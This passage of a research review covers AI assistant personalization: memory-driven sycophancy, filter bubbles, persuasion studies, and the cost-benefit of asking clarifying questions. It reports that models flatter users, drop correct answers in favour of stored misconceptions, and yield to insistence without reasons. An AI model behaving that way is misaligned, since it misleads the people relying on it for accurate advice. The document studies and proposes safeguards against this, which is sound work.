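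With no context, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Memory profiles raised it by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 2 to 12 points for these three models. The prompts with memory profiles also included an instruction to personalize, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the information itself. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of context.

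Some of the increase in sycophancy came from the long context rather than from information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 9 points, after long conversations that contained no personal details. Researchers who compare personalized answers with answers to a bare prompt may therefore attribute an effect of the long context to personalization.

The students also rated how closely short explanations of policy matched their political views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Context alone made no significant difference. But ratings were roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points higher when the model could accurately infer a student's politics from the context than when it could not. This complicates the case for personalization, because an assistant that understands a user better can echo more of that user's views.

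Memory systems can introduce a further problem by storing what a user said but not the model's reply. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested three commercial memory products. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked the model a related question with a known or widely agreed answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the answer implied by the misconception.

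When GPT-5.2 was given the full conversation, it changed its answer on 1.1% of science and medical questions and 5.7% of moral ones. When it was given memories from the product Mem0 instead, it did so on 3.5% and 41.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on moral questions rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The conversations were artificial and designed to contain a mistaken belief, so these figures don't show how often models change their answers in ordinary use.

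Suppose a son writes that his mother is stubborn, not confused, and the assistant explains why her symptoms could point to dementia. The memory system stores "User believes his mother is stubborn, not confused" and drops the explanation. When he later asks why she has left the stove on again, the assistant's memory contains only his original belief. In the experiments, sycophancy fell sharply if the user had admitted the mistake during the conversation, from 42.1% to 6.9% for Mem0 on moral questions. A correction from the assistant alone made almost no difference with Mem0, but it helped more with the other two products.

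Removing every profile and memory would still leave the sycophancy that preference tuning added in PRISM-X.

### Whether users change their minds

Researchers have to measure users to find out whether agreement changes them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 American adults to consider controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. One of three groups read a fixed statement opposing their view. The other two groups debated a GPT-4o chatbot that started on the opposite side, and in one of these groups the chatbot also had information about the participant's background and opinions.

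People's opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points on a five-point scale, in either direction, after reading the statement, 0.87 after debating the standard chatbot and 0.93 after debating the personalized one. The standard chatbot's position changed by 1.19 points and the personalized one's by 1.48, usually towards the user. Participants did not find the personalized chatbot significantly more sycophantic than the standard one. Overall, the experiment found much more agreement from the chatbots than change in users' views. However, a ten-minute debate with an opponent cannot show how users' views would change after a year with an assistant that had agreed with them from the start.

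Researchers have also tested whether knowing about someone makes a model better at changing their mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared generic arguments with arguments personalized in three ways, including putting the person's initial view in the prompt and training a reward model on personal data. Personalization added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the change in attitudes (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Model size and training for persuasion had much larger effects.

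Other results are less clear. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to people's personalities or values can beat generic ones, and that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic facts about its opponent. But a comparison with human debaters doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, and called for systematic tests of personalization. The best estimate for political arguments is that tailoring has a small effect. That makes covert microtargeting less frightening, but it is little evidence about filter bubbles, which are supposed to preserve or harden people's views.

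*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice reduced people's prosocial intentions in personal conflicts. If the assistant tells the daughter arguing with her brother that she has done nothing wrong, she may be less willing to apologize or compromise, even if her opinion of nursing homes never changes.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a preregistered trial in which 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The control group's chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, a second group's received summaries of them, and a third group's received a description of the participant written from a long intake survey. Participants in both personalized groups noticed that the chatbot had more information about them.

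Feelings of closeness to the chatbot and ratings of its competence and usefulness grew at about the same rate in all three groups. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure explains these changes better than personalization does. Random assignment supports their conclusion about personalization, but the role of exposure is less certain. Everyone used a chatbot and answered the same questions every day, so some of the increase could come from growing used to the study.

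Personalization affected how people took advice and shared information. After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions to personalize may have caused this. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than the control group's and nearly caught up. The number of personal details people disclosed rose fastest in the memory group, although people in that group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. That comparison was exploratory and needs repeating.

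The trial doesn't directly test any of the three claims about narrowing, because it did not measure the range of the advice, how far the advice agreed with participants, or whether their opinions changed. It does test whether personalization makes people feel closer to an assistant and rely on it too much, which is one way a bubble could form. Personalization had no significant effect on closeness, or on how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the chatbot in a task at the end. Five days may be too short for such effects to appear, and people who choose their own topics might respond differently.

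### One default for everyone

A model that isn't personalized can also narrow what people see. Gârbacea argues that a model trained on pooled preferences spreads the dominant group's norms and style to billions of users, and could reduce the diversity of public discussion. For example, when users ask what a wedding looks like, a model may describe a Western one wherever they live. Jeripity Venkata found similarly individualist advice for users in almost every country, which fits this concern. But this doesn't show that users' values are converging, which would take a study of users over time.

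The two worries concern diversity across the population and diversity in what each user sees. Suppose that 60 of 100 families prefer outside care and 40 prefer to have the parent move in. A model with a shared default would tell all 100 about outside care. A perfectly personalized model would tell 60 about outside care and 40 about moving in, so the advice would vary more across the population, but no family would hear about the arrangement it wouldn't have chosen. Under the default, 40 families would at least hear an unfamiliar suggestion, though only because the model misread them, and the other 60 would hear nothing new.

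Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model which mirrors each user will reproduce the full range of opinion in society without challenging anyone. An average over users can therefore hide a filter bubble, so a developer has to look at the range of answers each user receives as well as the range across all users.

The persuasion results suggest that the risk from a shared default deserves at least as much attention as the risk from personalization. If personal information adds less than a point to a model's power to persuade, a model that gives everyone the same argument would still have most of that power. It could move many people in one direction, much as X's feed did. The persuasion experiments used models that were trying to change people's minds, so they don't show that ordinary assistants have this effect.

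### Safeguards against narrowing

A diversity constraint would set a minimum range for each answer. For example, a developer could require a personalized answer to include the main options that the generic answer would have. The assistant could reorder them, explain them differently and spend most of its words on the one the user prefers, but couldn't silently drop any. The daughter would get a full plan for the move, then a sentence saying that day centres, paid carers and nursing homes are available if things change. That sentence would take her a few seconds to read, far less time than a complete survey of the options in every answer.

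The hard part is deciding which options everyone should hear about. If the list comes from the generic answer, it omits any options that answer's raters overlooked, such as care shared among several relatives. Requiring answers to mention the listed options also works better against filter bubbles than against echo chambers, because a user who already distrusts nursing homes may dismiss a sentence about them or become more suspicious.

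Asking a model to limit its own personalization is easier but less effective. Wang and colleagues had five models consider, before answering, whether the profile and memories were necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personalization rose from 15.6 to 91.0. Useful-item recall rose by only 6 to 14 points and never exceeded 53%. An answer with no visible personalization isn't necessarily neutral, because a model can stop mentioning that someone is a retired police officer while that fact still affects what it leaves out.

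The obvious fix for memory is to store more than the user's side of a conversation. Bensal and colleagues tried including the assistant's replies when extracting memories and, separately, summarizing the whole conversation. Both reduced sycophancy in their tests, and the modified system remembered facts at least as well as existing products. This seems worth doing whatever one thinks of personalization, because storing only the user's side can preserve a mistake without its correction.

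Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that models mark disagreement openly in three ways. The model should say when a view is one of several reasonable ones (scoping), point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence (signalling), and change its position only for a reason, not because the user insists (repair). If the daughter says that her brother should give up his weekends, the assistant could say that some families would expect this and others would share the cost of a paid carer instead. It would have a reason to reconsider if she replied that he lives five minutes away, but not if she only repeated herself more angrily.

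In a small test by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user's view on contested questions and rarely gave good reasons for changing position. Preference training makes this hard to correct, because a rater who has just expressed annoyance will usually prefer the reply that gives in. Vishwarupe and colleagues also concede that somebody must decide what counts as a principled reason. A fair rule would apply to users of every culture, but models could apply it unevenly. If a model treats Western custom as normal, it will remind a Nigerian family that others would choose a nursing home, but won't remind an English family that others would have the mother move in.

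Gârbacea's rule that a model may adapt style but not facts is the easiest to state and, the results suggest, the easiest to satisfy. In PRISK, a profile lowered accuracy on standard tests by at most 4.3%. In the memory experiments with GPT-5.2, sycophancy stayed below 4% on science and medical questions but exceeded 40% on moral ones. The rule therefore gives the least protection on the questions where personalization changes answers most. It doesn't cover a question like "Was I unfair to my brother?", which is about neither style nor fact. It also allows omissions, since an assistant can leave out every nursing home in the county without saying anything false.

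## When asking is better than steering, and when it is not

An assistant that could either guess what a user means or ask can compare the likely cost of each. Suppose a request has two possible readings, the second has probability p, and answering under the wrong reading costs the user L. If the assistant always picks the likelier reading, its expected cost is

L × min(p, 1 − p)

A question that would settle the matter is worth asking when the trouble of answering it is smaller than the loss the user can expect if the model acts without asking. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, call this loss expected regret and measure it against acting with full information.

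### The care request in numbers

In the request about the mother who can no longer live alone, let the first reading be a comparison of care options and the second be help with moving her in. Suppose a system is 80% sure that the user belongs to a community where 60% of people want help with the move. Elsewhere, only 20% do. The probability that this user wants help with the move is then

p = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

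The default answer is the comparison, while steering to the community's values produces a plan for the move. The table counts the burden on the user of answering a question as 1. It sets L at 10 for the care request and at 1 for a matter of tone that splits people the same way.

| Approach | Care request (L = 10) | Tone (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | 5.2 | 0.52 |
| Steering to the community | 4.8 | 0.48 |
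| One question | 1 | 1 |

For the care request, steering is slightly better than the default, and asking a question is much better than either. Better information about the user's group would not change this. Even if the system knew for certain who belonged to the community, and planned a move for members and gave everyone else the comparison, the average cost would still be 3.6, because many people disagree with the majority of their own group.

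For tone, asking a question carries about twice the loss of guessing. Asking could still be better if the assistant remembers the answer, since three guesses about tone add up to a loss of 1.44, more than that of one question. This is a reason to put tone in the assistant's settings instead of asking about it in each conversation.

With L = 10, a question is no longer worth asking once the system is more than 90% sure which reading the user wants. A custom such as *taarof* might meet that standard, but a 60% majority does not. The values for L and for the burden of a question are only illustrative, but the result for the care request doesn't depend on them much, because asking remains the best choice unless answering the question is nearly half as bad as being misread.

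People weigh similar things when they help each other. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 125 people how they would reply in situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. People tended to list every option when there were few, but when there were many and the customer's preference was unclear, they more often asked what the customer wanted. In a second experiment, 118 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to ask before carrying out an instruction. An unclear instruction raised the rating by about 20 points, while a potentially serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door, raised it by only 4.5. People seem to respond to the stakes, but less than the formula suggests.

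### Who gets the wrong answer

The default and steering are about equally bad for users on average, but they affect different people. The next table shows what happens to 100 users for whom the system's estimates are correct.

| Users | Number | Misread by default | Misread by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who want help with the move | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Members who want the comparison | 32 | 0 | 32 |
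| Non-members who want help with the move | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Non-members who want the comparison | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 48 |

The default gives the wrong answer to the community's typical members, while steering gives the wrong answer to its atypical members and to most of the people the system has mistaken for members. Steering makes four fewer errors in total, but it changes the answer for all 100 users, helping 52 and harming 48.

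Some of these errors may also be worse than others. A daughter who wants a nursing home for her mother may already be hearing from every relative that the mother should move in, so an assistant that repeats this could do her more harm than a useless price list would do someone else. If the harm of being misread were 12 instead of 10 for each of the 32 atypical members, the average harm from steering would be 5.4, which is worse than the default. But the useless price list could be the more harmful error if the families who want help with the move are poorer.

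A question spreads the cost more evenly. Everyone does a little work, including those who would have received the right answer anyway.

### When a reply doesn't settle the matter

The comparison so far assumes that users' replies are always right. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general formula that works for uncertain replies too:

net value of a question = Σ P(reply) × V(belief after the reply) − V(belief now) − c

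V is the expected value of the best answer the assistant can give based on its beliefs at that point, the sum is over the possible replies, and c is the value lost by asking. Asking helps only if some reply would change what the assistant does.

Suppose 90% of replies to the care question are right, because some users misunderstand it or haven't made up their minds. The average loss from asking is then 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, still far below the 4.8 for steering. If one user in ten also leaves without replying, with a loss of 10 each, the average rises to 2.8. When everyone replies, asking is better than steering as long as more than 62% of replies are right.

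The same question can be worthless when the system is already fairly sure. Suppose that 90% of users like this one want help with the move, and the user's reply points to the comparison. If one reply in ten is wrong, the two readings are equally likely, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the comparison to the plan. This is a reason to ask clearer questions, but it doesn't justify overriding a plain statement such as "She's going into a home on Friday."

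Dong and colleagues applied their formula to games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess of an animal. Their method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task.

However, the method relies on the language model's own estimates of what the user might want. A model that wrongly estimates that only 5% of such users want help with the move will calculate an expected loss of 0.5 from guessing and never ask, although the default's true expected loss is 5.2. Misreading users therefore makes the model less likely to ask the question that would correct its mistake. Developers could reduce this problem by taking the probabilities from surveys, or by requiring the model to ask before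 giving high-stakes family advice, however confident it is.

Asking questions has another drawback, since Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered them spent less time checking the model's response.

### Answering under a stated assumption

An assistant can also answer at once and say what it has assumed. It might start its plan for the move with "I've assumed that your mother will live with you. I can also compare other places if you're considering them." Users who wanted that plan don't need to reply.

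Suppose correcting the assumption is a loss of 1 to the user, the same as answering a question. If everyone who is misread corrects it, the expected loss is 0.48, about half that of asking. If only half do, it is 0.48 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) = 2.64. Stating the assumption is better than asking only if at least 88% of misread users correct it. That is a lot to expect when the advice is about family, because a user may take the assumption as a judgement of what her family ought to do and not correct it. It also matters whether the mistake can be undone. An assistant can rewrite a plan, but if it has already cancelled the mother's carers, it may not be able to get them back.

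Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that considers possible corrections when deciding whether to ask a question. It lists and weights several things the user might mean, then simulates how the user would reply to a question or correct an answer. It asks only if asking has a higher expected value than answering. The researchers tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was the only method compared that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers. It often calculated that asking had no advantage over answering and being corrected.

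In a second test, the system planned household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who prefers non-dairy milk, and could not rely on corrections. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. A method that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than the system. Asking more questions therefore does not always help, although the users were simulated and real ones may be less consistent.

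Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, looked at how conversations go when a model assumes too much or asks too much. They gave GPT-5.4 ambiguous requests under different instructions, again with a simulated user. These are the results for factual questions:

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Average conversation length | Final accuracy | Conversations without an error of either kind |
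|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 63% | 32% |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 | 60% | 25% |
| Guidance based on both kinds of error | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 65% | 39% |

The last column also counts irrelevant questions as errors. Telling the model to ask prevented most wrong assumptions but made the conversations more than twice as long, largely because the model kept asking about things it had already covered. Accuracy hardly changed, since the simulated user pointed out every wrong assumption. The experiment therefore understates the harm of guessing with people who miss a mistake or don't bother to correct it. The models also weren't told to state their assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

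A third option is to answer every likely reading in one reply. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to list each interpretation with its own answer. Training rewarded the model for covering as many valid answers as possible when a request was ambiguous, and penalized extra interpretations when it was clear. The model covered more valid answers than the comparison methods on questions about a text and requests to search a database.

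For the care request, the reply could have two headings, "If she will live with you" and "If you are comparing other places". Users could skip the part they don't need. But the method suits requests with only a few interpretations. Saparina and Lapata set a maximum of five and suggest that clarifying questions may work better when there are more.

### Using population patterns to choose questions

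Knowledge about other people can help an assistant decide what to ask. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, a system that uses people's complete preference profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. It asks a new user the question that should reveal most about the rest of their profile, updates its estimates after the reply, and then picks the next question. In one example, it asks two users whether they like a conversational tone, then asks the one who does about humour and the one who doesn't about formal definitions.

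CAPE uses these patterns both to choose questions and to fill in preferences it never asked about. If a user said that her mother would move in, a similar system might conclude that she also expects her brothers to share the costs, because people who say this often want that too. This is still a guess based on other people, though it starts from something she said rather than from her nationality.

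Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions, with 50 simulated users for each problem. Users cared about only two to four preferences on average, such as the level of detail or the use of examples. CAPE could ask five questions before another model wrote the answer. In the table, an answer written with no knowledge of anyone's preferences scores 0, and one written with the user's full profile scores 100.

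| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask informative questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the population average. CAPE's five questions added only four to six points, and the scores don't subtract the effort of answering them. A user who minds being asked might reasonably prefer the average. Asking badly can also be worse than relying on a good assumption, since the small model that simply asked questions did far worse than the population average.

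These results apply to the tone column in the worked example, because most of the preferences concerned how to explain an answer. They are weaker evidence about the care request, where the average may be close to an even split and a wrong guess matters more. An assistant could reasonably use population patterns to guess that a user prefers worked examples, and still ask where the mother is going to live. Bose and colleagues warn that the learned patterns could carry social biases, and recommend letting users correct what the system infers.

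### When a remembered preference becomes doubtful

Whether an assistant should act or ask can change during a conversation. If a user said last month that her mother would move in, the assistant can act on this without asking again. If she now mentions visiting a nursing home, it should probably check whether the plan has changed. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, using 500 dialogues in five languages. In each, an earlier preference was established, had become uncertain, or had been revised. Three people judged each dialogue by choosing between replies that used different strategies.

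| Strategy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the earlier preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing to one | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Change course to fit the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

When the preference was uncertain, judges chose a reply that asked or checked something 55% of the time, and few wanted the assistant to carry on as before. But more than a quarter preferred a reply that offered options, which the user can read without answering anything. The judges were also reading other people's dialogues, so they didn't have to answer the questions they approved of.

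Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, adapted much less than people wanted. When they wrote their own replies, they used an acceptable strategy 83% of the time for established preferences but only 37% of the time for uncertain ones, where they mostly kept acting on the old preference. When the researchers gave them four replies to choose from in uncertain cases, they picked an acceptable one 82% of the time, so they could often recognize good behaviour that they didn't produce.

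Instructions and examples didn't reliably fix this. They often made the models more cautious in general, which helped with uncertain preferences but hurt with established ones. Training worked better. Across four open models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable strategies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward that tied the strategy represented in the model's activations to people's choices raised it to 65.5%. The training and test conversations were synthetic, so it is unclear how well these gains would carry over to people whose views change less neatly.

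### Letting users set the controls

A control in the settings lets users steer the model without describing their preferences in every request. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, tried three versions with 14 people in the United States and Canada. All three changed the activations of Gemma 2 9B along a single scale, such as from budget to luxury:

- a slider that the user could move at any time;
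- a calibration step, in which the user compared pairs of answers before the conversation;
- automatic learning, in which the system adjusted the scale when the user seemed dissatisfied.

A fourth chatbot had no steering, so users had to state their preferences in their messages. Each participant first rated their own preferences from 1 to 10, then used all four chatbots for everyday tasks such as choosing gifts or restaurants. The correlation between those ratings and the chatbots' answers was 0.59 with calibration, 0.46 with the slider, 0.26 with automatic learning and 0.11 with messages alone. Only the first two were statistically significant.

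The calibration result is less impressive than it looks. The strength chosen during calibration had almost no correlation (0.04) with the preferences expressed in the answers. In one case, calibration settled on cheap gifts for someone who then repeatedly asked for more luxurious ones. Some of the match therefore came from users correcting the system in conversation.

The four chatbots did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how much control people felt they had. Of the 14 participants, six gave their highest rating to the slider, five to automatic learning and three to calibration. Some enjoyed not having to make choices, while one felt judged when the system inferred a preference they hadn't intended. This suggests offering a choice of controls, though the sample is too small to show how common each view is.

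A slider suits tone or price, which vary by degrees and come up often. It seems less suited to deciding where a user's mother should live, because the user could set "family duty" to 80 and still want a nursing home in this case.

None of the experiments with real people directly compared asking a clarifying question with steering to a community's values. Bo and colleagues came closest, because calibration is a way of asking and automatic learning is a way of guessing, but none of their chatbots steered by a user's community or asked a clarifying question about a particular request. The other experiments compared questions with direct answers or with people's own descriptions. A direct test would randomly assign people facing a real family decision to get either a clarifying question or an answer steered to their community's values, and would report results separately for those who disagree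 with most of their community.
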